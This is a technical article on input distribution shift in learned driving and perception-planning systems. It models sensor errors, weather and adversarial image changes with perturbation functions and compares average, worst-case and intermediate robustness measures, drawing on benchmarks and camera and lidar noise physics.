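# Input distribution shift in learned perception-planning systems: sensor error, adversarial interference and environmental disturbance

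## Perception-planning systems and the inputs they were built for

A perception-planning system turns sensor data into a planned motion or a control command. It may be a chain of modules, some learned from data, or a single neural network. Driverless cars, aircraft and robot arms use such systems. Engineers build and test each system on a particular set of inputs, but in use it also receives others, such as images of a darker street, blurred camera images, or images of road markings that someone has tampered with. Input distribution shift is the difference between the inputs a system receives in use and those it was built and tested on.

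### From the street to the steering wheel

*nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) describes two Renault Zoes, small electric cars with identical sensors, that recorded a public driving dataset in Boston and Singapore. Each car has six cameras, which take 12 images a second. A spinning laser scanner (lidar) on the roof measures the distance to surrounding surfaces up to 70 metres away. Five radars reach up to 250 metres and measure the speed of objects directly, and a satellite and inertial unit tracks the car's own motion. Suppose that one of these cars has to drive itself, and that a pedestrian ahead is about to step off the kerb.

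*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical driving system as a fixed sequence of steps. The sensors turn light, laser echoes and radio echoes into raw measurements. A localisation module compares those measurements with a stored map to work out where the car is. The perception module turns pixels and laser points into a list of objects, such as a pedestrian, each with a type, a position and a velocity. The prediction module forecasts where each object will go over the next several seconds. The planner then chooses a trajectory for the car, which might slow it down and leave the pedestrian a wider gap, and the controller converts that trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands. If the perception module misses the pedestrian, even a good planner cannot take them into account.

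In *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline*, Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues (2024) ran a driving system that implements the later part of this chain, using the Zoes' recordings. A learned forecaster takes in the past motion of other road users, a planner samples possible trajectories, and a controller follows the one the planner selects. They write x for the input, f for the whole chain of modules, and C for a cost function that scores the output, with lower scores better. The input need not be an image. In their driving system it includes the tracked positions of other road users, which perception would supply in a complete car.

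Instead of a chain of modules, a single network can map the Zoe's six camera images directly to a trajectory. Training compares that trajectory with a competent driver's and adjusts every layer together, so the network can form whatever internal features help with driving. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, find weaknesses in both designs. In a modular stack, engineers may tune perception to a detection score that has little to do with good planning, and the predictor may produce forecasts that the planner cannot use. Joint training reduces that mismatch but makes failures harder to trace. It also allows the network to rely on the car's own speed or route while making little use of the images.

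Companies disagree about how far to take end-to-end learning. According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing networks that turn raw sensor data into steering commands, while Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, says a pure version of this design does not meet its safety bar at its scale of operation. Waymo has a commercial interest in that conclusion because its own system is a hybrid. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that learns end to end but also produces explicit representations of objects and road elements, which a separate validation layer can use to check each trajectory.

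For studying input shift, both designs can be treated as a function f from sensor data to motion, and both can fail on unfamiliar data. The practical difference is that a modular stack produces an intermediate list of detected objects, which an engineer can inspect to find, for example, that a pedestrian was missing.

### The input distribution

The input distribution, D, is the probability distribution of the inputs x on which engineers build and test the system. It is an idealisation, and in practice engineers have only a finite sample from it. For the Zoe, the sample is 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each. About 55% of the annotated frames come from Boston and the rest from three districts of Singapore; 19.4% show rain and 11.6% were taken at night. Caesar and colleagues list sun, rain and cloud among the weather on their routes, but not snow.

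D also differs from ordinary driving. The nuScenes team hand-picked interesting scenes from 15 hours of recordings, including busy intersections, construction sites, ambulances and jaywalkers. An uneventful hour on an empty country road would be ordinary for most drivers but poorly represented in this D.

Builders also define a system's operational design domain, the conditions in which they intend it to work. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, point out that this domain does not coincide with the region that a model has learned. For a traffic-sign detector designed for European roads, a Chinese sign is outside the intended domain, while a rare European sign is inside it, but the model may never learn that sign if only a few training images show it. A car operating within its intended domain can therefore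 still meet inputs that its training hardly covered.

The most studied kind of distribution shift is covariate shift, in which the inputs (which statisticians call covariates) change but the right answer for each input does not. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that then has to work at night. The pedestrian in front of the Zoe looks darker and has less contrast, but is still a pedestrian, and braking is still correct. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do the same with cartoons.

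Some shifts also change the correct output for a given input. Traffic keeps left in Singapore and right in Boston, so if engineers trained the Zoe only in Boston and sent it to Singapore, the same view of an empty road would call for a different lane. A sensor fault can have a similar effect. If a knock turns the front camera a few degrees to one side, an image that used to show the road straight ahead now appears when the car is pointing at the road's edge, so the same pixels call for a different steering angle even though the street has not changed. Covariate shift is a good first description of most cases below, but it is worth checking whether it holds in each one.

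### Why unfamiliar inputs cause failures

Training adjusts a network until its outputs are right, or nearly right, on samples from D. Many different functions can fit those samples equally well and still give different outputs for an input that resembles none of them. Training gives no particular reason to expect that the network has learned a function that is correct on such an input.

*Source-Free Adaptation to Measurement Shift via Bottom-Up Feature Restoration* (Eastwood, Mason and colleagues, 2021) treats an image as a rendering of an underlying scene (the shapes and positions of objects) under certain conditions (the lighting, the camera). A good network extracts the scene and ignores the conditions. When the conditions change, the layers that extract the scene may no longer produce the same features from it, and later layers then work from poorer information.

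Networks also learn shortcuts. If every construction cone in the training data stands in the car's path and comes with a lane change, a network can learn to change lanes whenever a cone appears, without any general notion of an obstacle. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tests for this with 100 pairs of routes in the driving simulator CARLA. The routes in each pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains a single deliberate change, such as a cone in the neighbouring lane, an animal in place of a pedestrian, or a road that vehicles block completely. Across seven recent learned models, the average success rate was 22.8% lower in relative terms on the changed routes than on the familiar ones.

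One of the seven, PlanT 2.0, uses no camera. It receives the exact positions of objects from the simulator, yet its success rate still fell from 85% to 58%. Perception error cannot explain that drop, so the weakness must lie in what the model learned about planning. The experiment was in simulation, and Gerstenecker and colleagues do not argue that the figures carry over directly to real roads, but the pairing makes it hard to attribute a drop to anything except the change itself.

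*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a survey by Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), points out that unfamiliar inputs are not always dangerous and familiar ones are not always safe. The effect of a shift also varies greatly with what changes. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) changed one factor at a time and reports that driving accuracy fell by about 31% from day to night, about 31% from rural to urban scenes, and only about 7% from dry weather to rain. From night to day, it fell by 67%. A human driver would find daylight easier, but which conditions are hard for a learned system depends on D.

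### Three sources of shift

Deglurkar and colleagues name sensor errors, adversarial interference and environmental disturbances as possible causes of input shift. They represent all three as one known function with an adjustable parameter, applied to every input. The three differ in where they enter the perception-planning chain and in who or what produces them.

Sensor error corrupts the measurement without changing the scene. If the mounting of the Zoe's front camera works loose and vibration blurs its images, the pedestrian is still as visible to anyone in the street, and the lidar still records an obstacle at the right distance. Such faults are unintentional and can result from wear, a manufacturing defect or a software mistake. A change of hardware can have the same effect even when nothing is broken. In *Improving Robustness for ADS*, a dissertation on automated driving, von Stein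 (2025) treats replacing a sensor as a cause of input shift, because the new device produces slightly different data from the one used in training.

An environmental disturbance changes the scene itself, or the air and light through which the sensors observe it, so it can affect several sensors at once. Fog between the Zoe and the pedestrian lowers the contrast in every camera that faces that way and weakens the lidar's echoes. Six cameras are then little better than one, but a different kind of sensor helps more. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) reports that radar can detect objects through heavy rain, fog and dust that obscure cameras.

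Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (FSD), relies on cameras alone, with no other type of sensor as a backup. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, is investigating how the software handles glare and airborne material that obscures the view. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes that investigators reviewed, the software failed to detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until immediately before impact. NHTSA has moved the case to a more detailed engineering analysis and has not yet reached a final finding.

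Adversarial interference is a deliberate attempt to make the system fail, and it can alter either the scene or the measurement. Ferreira and colleagues mention black lines that an attacker paints on a road so that a model misclassifies them as lane markings. Every camera on the Zoe records these lines accurately, so this attack changes the scene. An attacker with access to the car's software could instead corrupt the measurement by altering the pixels after capture. Unlike accidental disturbances such as dust on a lens, both changes are chosen for the harm they do. An attacker can search for inputs that make the network fail, so those inputs are a risk even if they would almost never arise by accident.

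An attack can look normal in a camera image. In one *Fail2Drive* scenario, a wall blocks the road, and in most versions the wall has a full-size picture of a road printed on it. The four strongest models fell from near-perfect scores to zero. One of them has a lidar, which could measure the distance to the wall whatever was printed on it, but that model still drove on.

### Cases that are hard to classify

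Mud on a camera lens is hard to assign to a single category. It comes from the road, which suggests an environmental disturbance. But it spoils only one camera's view, and a clean camera beside it would still record a pedestrian clearly, which suggests sensor error. If somebody threw the mud on purpose, it is also adversarial interference.

If problems are classified by where they enter the system, mud on a sensor is a sensor error, whatever put it there. This is useful because the same remedies apply regardless of the cause. Waymo (2026) lists raindrops, road grime and ice as problems for ordinary car cameras. Its sixth-generation vehicle hardware addresses them with built-in cleaning systems, and with lidar and radar as backup when a camera's view is limited. A single storm can cause both an environmental disturbance, when rain in the air affects every sensor on the car, and a sensor error,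 when a drop lands on one lens.

Other researchers divide the field differently. Eastwood and colleagues group lighting, weather and changes of camera as "measurement shift", because in each case the objects are the same and the network only has to recover the features it used before. This grouping is useful for repairing a network. Hodge and colleagues keep system faults and environmental changes separate but add sampling bias, where the training data left out something that already existed in the world. The Zoe's first snowfall fits under sampling bias as well as weather. Neither scheme lists attacks as a separate cause of covariate shift, which a classification needs to do if it covers systems that face deliberate interference.

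### Open loop and closed loop

In an open-loop test, engineers feed recorded inputs to the system and score its outputs. If the Zoe's planner brakes for the pedestrian, the next image still comes from wherever the recording car went. Waymo compares this to stepping into a video replay, in which the other traffic moves but does not react to the car. In closed loop, on a real road or in a simulator that responds, the system's actions change its next inputs.

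Open-loop tests require little computing and are easy to repeat. But Guan and colleagues explain that they cannot measure whether a system recovers from its own mistakes, and that they can penalise a safe trajectory merely because the recorded driver took another. Closed-loop simulation can measure recovery, but it requires more computing, and its simulated images may differ from real ones, which is itself a distribution shift.

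In closed loop, the system's own driving can also shift its inputs, a cause separate from sensor error, adversarial interference and environmental disturbance. If the Zoe drifts slightly towards the kerb, its cameras show the street from a position that the careful human drivers in the training data seldom occupied. The next command is then more likely to be wrong, and the drift can grow. Von Stein likewise counts the system's own evolving state among the causes of shifted inputs.

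Deglurkar and colleagues treat each pass through the chain as an open-loop decision. In their setup, x can include a history of observations and the output can be a sequence of actions, so one pass can cover a stretch of driving. A closed-loop test is needed for errors that build up over many passes, as each pass changes the next input.

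## The perturbation function p_epsilon and who sets its parameter

The perturbation function, p_epsilon, is the known function with which Deglurkar and colleagues represent all three sources of shift. They draw an input x from D, replace it with p_epsilon(x), and run the system f on the result. The shift parameter epsilon sets how much the input changes and in which direction. Usually epsilon = 0 leaves x as it was. The average cost then depends only on epsilon:

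F(epsilon) = E[C(f(p_epsilon(x)))], where E is the average over inputs x from D.

F(0) is the system's ordinary average cost, and the rise from F(0) to F(epsilon) is the harm the shift does. The values of epsilon that keep F below a chosen threshold c form the tolerated set, which engineers can estimate by sampling.

### The shifted distribution

Changing every input changes the distribution of inputs. The shifted distribution, D_epsilon, gives a set of inputs A the probability that p_epsilon sends an x from D into A. Mathematicians call this the pushforward of D. F(epsilon) is the average cost under D_epsilon, and the proof is short when D contains finitely many inputs. Write g(x) for C(f(x)). By definition,

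F(epsilon) = sum over x of D(x) × g(p_epsilon(x)).

Now group together all the inputs x that p_epsilon turns into the same shifted input x′. Each member of a group contributes the same cost, g(x′), and the probabilities in the group add up to D_epsilon(x′). Therefore

F(epsilon) = sum over x′ of D_epsilon(x′) × g(x′).

For continuous distributions, integrals replace the sums. The result is useful because nobody has a formula for the distribution of street images, shifted or not. To estimate F(epsilon), engineers only need a sample of recorded images and a program that computes p_epsilon.

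Many cost functions also depend on a correct answer y, such as the true position of the pedestrian. D is then a distribution over pairs (x, y), and the shift turns each pair into (p_epsilon(x), y). This assumes that the correct answer stays the same, which is usually safe for recognising objects but much less safe for planning, as the fog example at the end of this section shows.

### Brightness and clipping

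One of the systems that Deglurkar and colleagues test uses an aircraft's cameras to look for vehicles on the runway before landing. They shift its images by adding the same number to every pixel:

p_epsilon(x) = clip(x + epsilon, 0, 255).

The clip operation sets pixel values below 0 to 0 and values above 255 to 255, the limits of an ordinary digital image. A positive epsilon makes the image lighter and a negative one makes it darker.

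Clipping permanently removes some of the image's detail. Without it, subtracting epsilon would restore the original image exactly. Suppose that in one of the Zoe's images the pedestrian's dark coat has a pixel value of 20 and the shaded wall behind it has a value of 45. At epsilon = −30, the coat becomes 0 and the wall 15, so they still differ by 15. At epsilon = −50, both become 0. Adding 50 afterwards gives 50 for both, so the coat's outline is still lost. At the bright end, epsilon = 60 turns all 61 values from 195 to 255 into 255, which leaves 196 distinct levels out of 256.

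Part of the rise in F at large values of epsilon may come from a badly trained network, but part comes from information that the image no longer contains. More training can't recover that information, which could only come from another sensor or an earlier image.

Clipping can also turn two different images into the same one, such as a dark street with a pedestrian and the same street without one. The merged image then has a probability distribution over right answers instead of a single one, so this is no longer a pure covariate shift. Calculating F(epsilon) requires only the weaker condition that each original scene keeps its own y.

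### Several parameters, noise and order

Epsilon can be a vector. Deglurkar and colleagues use two numbers for their driving system. One changes the acceleration that the system last recorded for a nearby road user by up to ±5, and the other changes that road user's steering rate by up to ±π. They then recompute the road user's past path to match.

*Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, Hassani and Pappas, 2020) calls the same idea a "model of natural variation". Rotating an image takes one parameter, the angle. Recolouring the background of a handwritten digit takes three, for red, green and blue. Adding an arbitrary pattern takes one for each pixel value in the image, and the classical attack on image classifiers is this case with a limit on the size of the pattern. With a single parameter, the images that p can make from one original lie along a curve in the space of all possible images,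 whereas with a free choice for every pixel they fill a region around the original. Searching the curve is far easier, but it covers only the changes that the single parameter can produce.

Some disturbances are random even at a fixed strength. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), for example, simulates fog with a different cloud pattern in every image. Such disturbances need a second argument n, a random pattern drawn anew for each image, as in p_epsilon(x, n) = clip(x + epsilon × n, 0, 255), where epsilon sets the pattern's strength. F(epsilon) is then an average over both x and n. Treating the pair (x, n) as the input makes p_epsilon deterministic again, so the derivation above still holds.

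Real inputs often undergo several changes, and the order matters. Adding 40 to a pixel value of 100 and then multiplying by 1.5 gives 210, while multiplying first gives 190. In *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022) let an attacker choose both the order and the strengths of changes in hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation. Compared with a random order, the best order their search found raised the attack's success rate by an average of 9% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and by 7% on the larger ImageNet collection.

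Physics fixes most of the order in which natural disturbances occur. Fog acts on the light before it reaches the lens, blur arises in the lens, the sensor adds noise, and compression comes last. A test program that adds noise first and then blurs the image smooths away much of the noise, which a real camera would not do. A test program can also include extra steps that go unnoticed. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that they saved their images as lightly compressed JPEG files, so every image with added noise also has slight compression damage.

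### Severity levels

Many benchmarks replace a continuous epsilon with a few severity levels. ImageNet-C, by Hendrycks and Dietterich, applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, fog and frost, at five levels each. To score a network on one kind of corruption, they add up its error rates over the five levels and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network. ResNet-50 scored 66 on fog, which means it made 66% as many errors as AlexNet.

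The five levels are a coarse grid of epsilon values, so they show only roughly how fast performance falls. If a system works at level 3 and fails at level 4, they do not show where between the two it began to fail. The same level can also differ in severity from one kind of corruption to another. Fog often hides an object more than a brightness change does, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors on each corruption by AlexNet's.

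Adding up the levels with equal weight also treats light and severe fog as equally common. Hendrycks and Dietterich's definition of corruption robustness weights each corruption by approximately how often it occurs in the world, and for a car those weights would depend on where it drives. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) points out that a robustness estimate also depends heavily on which corruptions the benchmark contains. If networks that withstand one corruption also tend to withstand another, a benchmark with both counts much the same ability twice. ImageNet-C has three kinds of noise and four kinds of blur, so these two families make up nearly half of the average.

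ImageNet-C is now mainly of historical interest as a test of unfamiliar inputs. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) found images with similar noise, blur and weather in LAION, a huge web collection on which many recent models train. The corruption functions have not changed since 2019, but the training distribution D now includes images like the ones they produce, so they hardly shift the input distribution for these models. A high score may mean that a model generalises well, or only that it has seen such images before. The replacement benchmark, also called LAION-C, uses artificial distortions that seldom occur on the web, such as mosaics of other pictures. Performance falls from nearly perfect to guessing across its five levels, so even strong models make errors at the harder ones.

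### Who sets epsilon

The same function, such as one that darkens the image, can describe a failing sensor, dusk or an attack. These differ in how epsilon gets its value and whether that value depends on the input. There are three main cases, each with its own measure of cost.

- **Chance sets epsilon.** Electronic noise may vary from frame to frame without regard to what the image shows. If Q is the distribution of epsilon, the natural measure is the average of F(epsilon) over Q.
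- **A whole scene shares one epsilon.** Dusk darkens every image from the street in the same way. Engineers who do not know how dark it will get, and do not want to guess at probabilities, can use the worst single value, max over epsilon of F(epsilon).
- **An opponent picks epsilon for each input.** An attacker who can alter the Zoe's pixels after capture can look at each image first and choose the most harmful change for it. The measure is E[max over epsilon of C(f(p_epsilon(x)))], with the maximum inside the average.

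These cases correspond only roughly to sensor error, environmental disturbance and adversarial interference. A knock that turns a camera happens by chance, but every later image shares the same epsilon. An attacker who paints lines on a road deliberately chooses one pattern for all the cars that will pass.

Hendrycks and Dietterich define adversarial robustness as the lowest accuracy over all small perturbations, with the minimum outside the average over images. Read literally, this formula applies one perturbation to the whole dataset, although they describe the worst case in words as one that an attacker tailors to the classifier. Later work on attacks, including the two papers in the next subsection, puts the worst case inside the average, so each image can have its own perturbation.

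The three measures always come in the same order:

E[max over epsilon of cost] ≥ max over epsilon of F(epsilon) ≥ average over epsilon of F(epsilon).

For the first inequality, fix any one value of epsilon. For every input, the worst cost over all values is at least the cost at this one. Averaging over inputs shows that the left-hand side is at least F(epsilon). Since this is true for every epsilon, it is true for the one that makes F largest. The second inequality holds because an average cannot exceed the largest of the numbers in it. (If no single value attains the maximum, the least upper bound takes its place, and the argument is the same.)

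A small example shows how much the measures can differ. Suppose D contains two equally likely street images and epsilon can take three values. The cost is 1 if the system misses the pedestrian and 0 otherwise.

| | Darker | Lighter | Unchanged | Worst for this image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Image B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| F(epsilon) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | |

An opponent darkens image A and lightens image B, so the system fails on both and its failure rate is 1. A change applied to both images can cause a failure on only one of them, so the highest failure rate is 1/2. If all three values of the change are equally likely, the average failure rate is 1/3. With a maximum acceptable failure rate of 0.4, the system would pass the test for random shifts and fail the other two.

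The opponent's advantage over dusk, 1 against 1/2, comes entirely from seeing the image before choosing epsilon. The advantage disappears if the same value of epsilon is worst for every image. For example, if darkness always did the most harm, the opponent could do no better than to darken every image. The advantage is therefore large for systems that fail under different values of epsilon on different images.

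### Between the average and the worst case

Random and worst-case tests can rank systems in opposite orders. Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, tested two networks on CIFAR-10, changing each pixel by at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. One network had ordinary training and the other had trained against adversarial attacks. The ordinary network had a lower average loss under random changes (0.453 against 0.733) but a far higher one under the worst changes that their attack could find (18.142 against 1.411).

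The gap can appear even without thousands of parameters. Another experiment limited epsilon to flips, small rotations, scaling and cropping, and the ordinary network's loss still rose from 0.450 on average to 5.625 under the worst change found for each image. Since a search can miss the worst case, the high figures from both experiments are lower bounds on the worst-case loss.

Rice and colleagues give a formula that ranges between the average loss over epsilon and the maximum. For each input, they raise the loss to a power q, average over epsilon, and take the q-th root. They then average the results over inputs. At q = 1 this gives the average loss, and as q grows, the value for each input approaches its maximum loss. In the example with two images, each image has a loss of 1 for one of the three values of epsilon and 0 for the other two, so the result is (1/3)^(1/q), which is about 0.33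 at q = 1, 0.58 at q = 2 and 0.90 at q = 10.

The loss is hard to estimate at high values of q, because rare, harmful perturbations dominate it and random sampling seldom finds them. At q = 1,000, the ordinary network's estimated loss was 1.216 with random sampling and 4.991 with a sampling method that moves towards harmful perturbations. A test that tries only random perturbations can therefore badly understate the loss an attacker could cause.

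In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) instead ignore a small fraction rho of the perturbations. For each input, they use the smallest number u such that the loss exceeds u with probability at most rho. In the example, each image fails for one third of the values, so u is 1 when rho is 0.1 and 0 when rho is 0.4. Unlike q, rho has a plain meaning, but its value can decide the result.

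They justify this measure by arguing that a few rare perturbations cause most of the worst-case difficulty, and that training against them lowers accuracy on normal images. When networks had to withstand 99% of the allowed perturbations on CIFAR-10, their training method beat every alternative they tried by six percentage points. This supports using the measure for sensor noise, where a failure that needs a one-in-a-million noise pattern may be tolerable, but not against an attacker, who will search for the patterns it leaves out.

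### How far the distribution moves

The Wasserstein distance W_1 measures the size of a shift as a single number. If D and D_epsilon are two heaps of sand of equal weight, W_1 is the smallest average distance the sand has to travel to turn the first heap into the second. Formally, W_1 is the lowest average distance ||x − x′|| over all ways of pairing inputs x from D with inputs x′ from D_epsilon.

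The perturbation function already provides one such pairing, since it joins each x to p_epsilon(x). The best pairing cannot be worse than this one, so

W_1(D, D_epsilon) ≤ E[||p_epsilon(x) − x||].

The two sides are equal for a brightness change without clipping, because every image moves by the same amount in the same direction and no pairing of images can reduce the average distance. In other cases the left side can be much smaller. Suppose a dataset contains every street image and its mirror image with equal probability, and p swaps left and right. This changes every asymmetrical image and reverses the direction in which a planner would have to steer, but D_epsilon is identical to D, so W_1 is 0.

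The bound is useful if the cost changes slowly with the input. If moving the input by a distance d never changes the cost by more than L × d, then F(epsilon) differs from F(0) by at most L times the right-hand side of the bound. But for images, the distance between pixel values is a poor measure of how much has changed for a driver.

A harmless change to an image can be larger in Euclidean distance than one that hides a pedestrian. A colour image with a million pixels has three million values. Adding 20 to each, with no clipping, moves the image by 20 × √3,000,000, or about 34,600, but a person would see the same street, slightly lighter. Painting out a distant pedestrian who covers 1,000 pixels, by changing each of the 3,000 values by 100, moves the image by 100 × √3,000, or about 5,500, which is less than a sixth as far.

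Using the largest change to any single pixel instead reverses the order in this example, 20 against 100. But the limit of 0.03 in the CIFAR-10 experiment is about 8 levels out of 255, so a guarantee within that limit would not cover a brightness change of 20. Hsiung and colleagues found that networks trained against small pixel changes remained vulnerable to changes of colour, brightness and rotation. Networks trained on combinations of such changes were, on average, 30% to 60% more accurate under these attacks. For semantic attributes, which are properties that a person would name, epsilon is usually a better measure of size than pixel distance, but only for comparing values of the same parameter.

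### Shifts in the mix of scenes

A perturbation function alters each scene in a collection but does not change which scenes the collection contains. If p_epsilon darkens the Zoe's daytime recordings, they still show daytime traffic and as many children on the pavement as before, so they do not represent a car that drives at night more often.

Reweighting describes that kind of shift without changing any images. Night frames make up 11.6% of the Zoe's dataset. To estimate the average cost for a car that drives half its time at night, engineers can multiply the cost of each night frame by 0.5/0.116, or about 4.3, and that of every other frame by 0.5/0.884, or about 0.57, and take the average. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) gives such shifts a parameter as well. For a yes-or-no attribute such as night, the parameter is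 a number added to its log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of night divided by the probability of day. In the Zoe's dataset, adding about 2.03 raises the share of night from 11.6% to 50%. The added number can also depend on other attributes, such as to make night more common only in cities.

Reweighting makes the estimate less precise. By the usual rule of thumb, 1,000 frames with these weights are about as informative as 410 unweighted ones, because the few night frames count for so much. Thams and colleagues warn that the estimate can become very unreliable when some weights are large. For small shifts they use an approximation that avoids the weights, and in a test on images of faces it found more harmful shifts in less time. They also limit the parameter, because an unlimited search can produce absurd results. In their medical example, the worst case without a limit is a hospital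 that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones.

Reweighting also cannot add conditions that are missing from the recordings. The Zoe's recordings contain no snow, for example, but a perturbation function can add it to the recorded streets. Representing winter realistically requires both methods, because snow changes how streets look and who is out on them.

### When p is the wrong function

The method assumes that engineers know p. They can write it down for rotation or added noise, but weather has no exact formula, so they have to rely on an approximation or on a generator, a model that learns the change from data. With either, F(epsilon) can be precise even though it describes a disturbance that never happens.

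In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested many networks that label every pixel of a street image, all trained on the same clear-weather photographs. They scored each network on artificially corrupted images and on real photographs of fog, night, rain and snow. They set the artificial corruptions to severity level 3 because earlier work had found level 1 too weak and level 5 too strong. They then measured the correlation between the two sets of scores, where 1 would mean that the artificial test perfectly predicts which networks do better in reality.

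The correlation was 0.759 averaged over all the artificial corruptions. It was 0.867 for snow, even though the artificial snow does not look much like real snow. It was only 0.349 for fog, and 0.270 for artificial brightness against real night. Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did, with a correlation of 0.680.

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial corruptions are, on the whole, a reliable substitute for real conditions. That is fair for ranking networks by general robustness, but it does not support using one artificial corruption to predict how a system will cope with the condition that corruption is named after. A correlation also reflects only the order and spacing of the scores, so it could be high even if every network did much worse in real snow than in artificial snow. Engineers still need photographs taken in fog to measure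 how much fog a car can handle.

### When the right plan changes

*Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* defines common corruptions as changes to an image's appearance that leave its meaning intact. This definition is often not enough for planning, because a plan must also account for the conditions that cause those changes.

Suppose fog limits the Zoe's view to 40 metres. With one second to react and firm braking at 7 metres per second squared, a car needs about 46 metres to stop from 70 km/h and about 28 metres from 50 km/h. On a clear day 70 km/h may be the right speed for that road, but in the fog a car at that speed could not stop in time for a pedestrian who comes into view straight ahead.

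If engineers add artificial fog to a recording from a clear day and score the planner by how closely it follows the original driver, a planner that slows down gets a worse score than one that ignores the fog. F(epsilon) then rises for the safer system. Engineers can fix this by making the cost function depend on epsilon too, for example by checking whether the car could stop within the distance it can see. Sensor errors cause this problem less often. If only the camera's image is blurred, the road is as clear as before and the original driver's path is still good, although a car with no other sensor to rely on should still slow down.

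## Sensor error

Many sensor errors have physical causes simple enough for engineers to write p_epsilon as a formula. They start from a recording x from a working sensor and calculate what a faulty sensor would have recorded.

### Cameras

Each pixel of a camera counts the electrons that incoming light releases. Photons arrive at random moments, so if a pixel collects N electrons on average, the count varies between exposures with variance N. The circuits that read the pixel add noise with a standard deviation of r electrons, whatever the brightness. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore

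N / √(N + r²).

If r = 5, a pixel on the pedestrian's dark coat that collects 100 electrons has a signal-to-noise ratio of 100/√125, or about 8.9. A pixel on a sunlit wall that collects 10,000 electrons has a ratio of 10,000/√10,025, or about 99.9. The wall pixel has more noise (about 100 electrons against 11), but the noise is 1% of its signal, compared with 11% for the coat pixel.

At night the camera amplifies the signal, and the noise with it. If it shows the coat's 100 electrons as a pixel value of 100, the noise has a standard deviation of about 11 levels. If 10,000 electrons produce the same pixel value, the noise is only 1 level. A function for this fault is

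p_epsilon(x, n) = clip(x + √(a × x + b) × n, 0, 255),

where n is a new standard normal random number for each pixel. Epsilon is the pair (a, b), in which a sets the photon noise and b the read noise. The formula applies to raw pixel values, which are proportional to the light received, before the camera's software adjusts the contrast.

Many tests use simpler noise. *Lost in Fog* (2026), which tests a driving model on 1,996 recorded scenarios, adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10 for typical sensor noise and 50 for heavy noise, so bright sky and a dark coat get the same amount. It also multiplies brightness by 0.4 to represent dusk or the entrance to a tunnel. This is an easier test than real darkness because multiplication shrinks the noise along with the signal, so the image keeps its daytime signal-to-noise ratio. In a real camera that received 40% of the light, the ratio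 would fall by about 37% where photon noise dominates, because √0.4 is about 0.63.

The other common camera faults have short formulas too.

| Fault | Typical cause | p_epsilon(x) | What epsilon measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong exposure | Automatic exposure reacts late at a tunnel exit | clip(2^epsilon × x, 0, 255) | Error in stops: −1 halves the light, +1 doubles it |
| Blur | Poor focus or vibration | Weighted average of nearby pixels | Width or length of the smear, in pixels |
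| Dead pixels | Damage to the sensor chip | (1 − m) × x + m × v | Share of pixels for which the mask m is 1; these stay at the value v |
| Compression | Limited data rate between camera and computer | decode(encode(x, epsilon)) | Size of the rounding step |
| Dirt on the lens | Mud, fingerprints, frost | (1 − epsilon × m) × x + epsilon × m × d | Opacity of dirt with shape m and colour d |

When vibration blurs an image, the length of the smear in pixels is the camera's turning speed in radians per second times the exposure time in seconds times the focal length in pixels. A loose camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels that turns at 0.5 radians per second during a 10-millisecond exposure produces a smear 5 pixels long. In the same camera's image, a pedestrian half a metre wide and 50 metres away is only 10 pixels wide.

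JPEG compression splits the image into small blocks, describes each block as a sum of wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a fixed step. With a step of 40, a pattern of strength 18 becomes 0 and disappears, while one of strength 22 becomes 40. This rounding removes faint, fine detail first, such as the outline of a distant coat.

Dead pixels and dirt stay in the same place in the image while the scene moves past, which makes them easier to detect. Software can fill in an isolated dead pixel from its neighbours, but not a patch of mud, which may cover a whole pedestrian. Ferreira and colleagues list two general remedies for sensor faults: adjusting the sensor's settings and switching to a backup.

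### Lidar

A lidar sends out a pulse of light and measures the time t until the echo returns. The distance is r = c × t / 2, where c is the speed of light, so a timing error of a tenth of a nanosecond moves a point by 1.5 centimetres. The function for range noise is r′ = r + epsilon × n, where epsilon is the standard deviation in metres. Range noise moves points towards or away from the scanner but not sideways, so a test program that adds independent noise to all three coordinates of a point simulates a different fault.

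Lidars also lose points. The simplest function deletes each point with probability epsilon, but the harm depends on which points are lost as well as how many. The Zoe's lidar has 32 beams spread over 40 degrees vertically. At 50 metres, neighbouring beams are about 1.1 metres apart, so only one or two of them hit a pedestrian. If one laser fails, the scanner loses about 3% of its points, and these may include every point on the pedestrian. Deleting a random 3% would usually leave all of the pedestrian's points.

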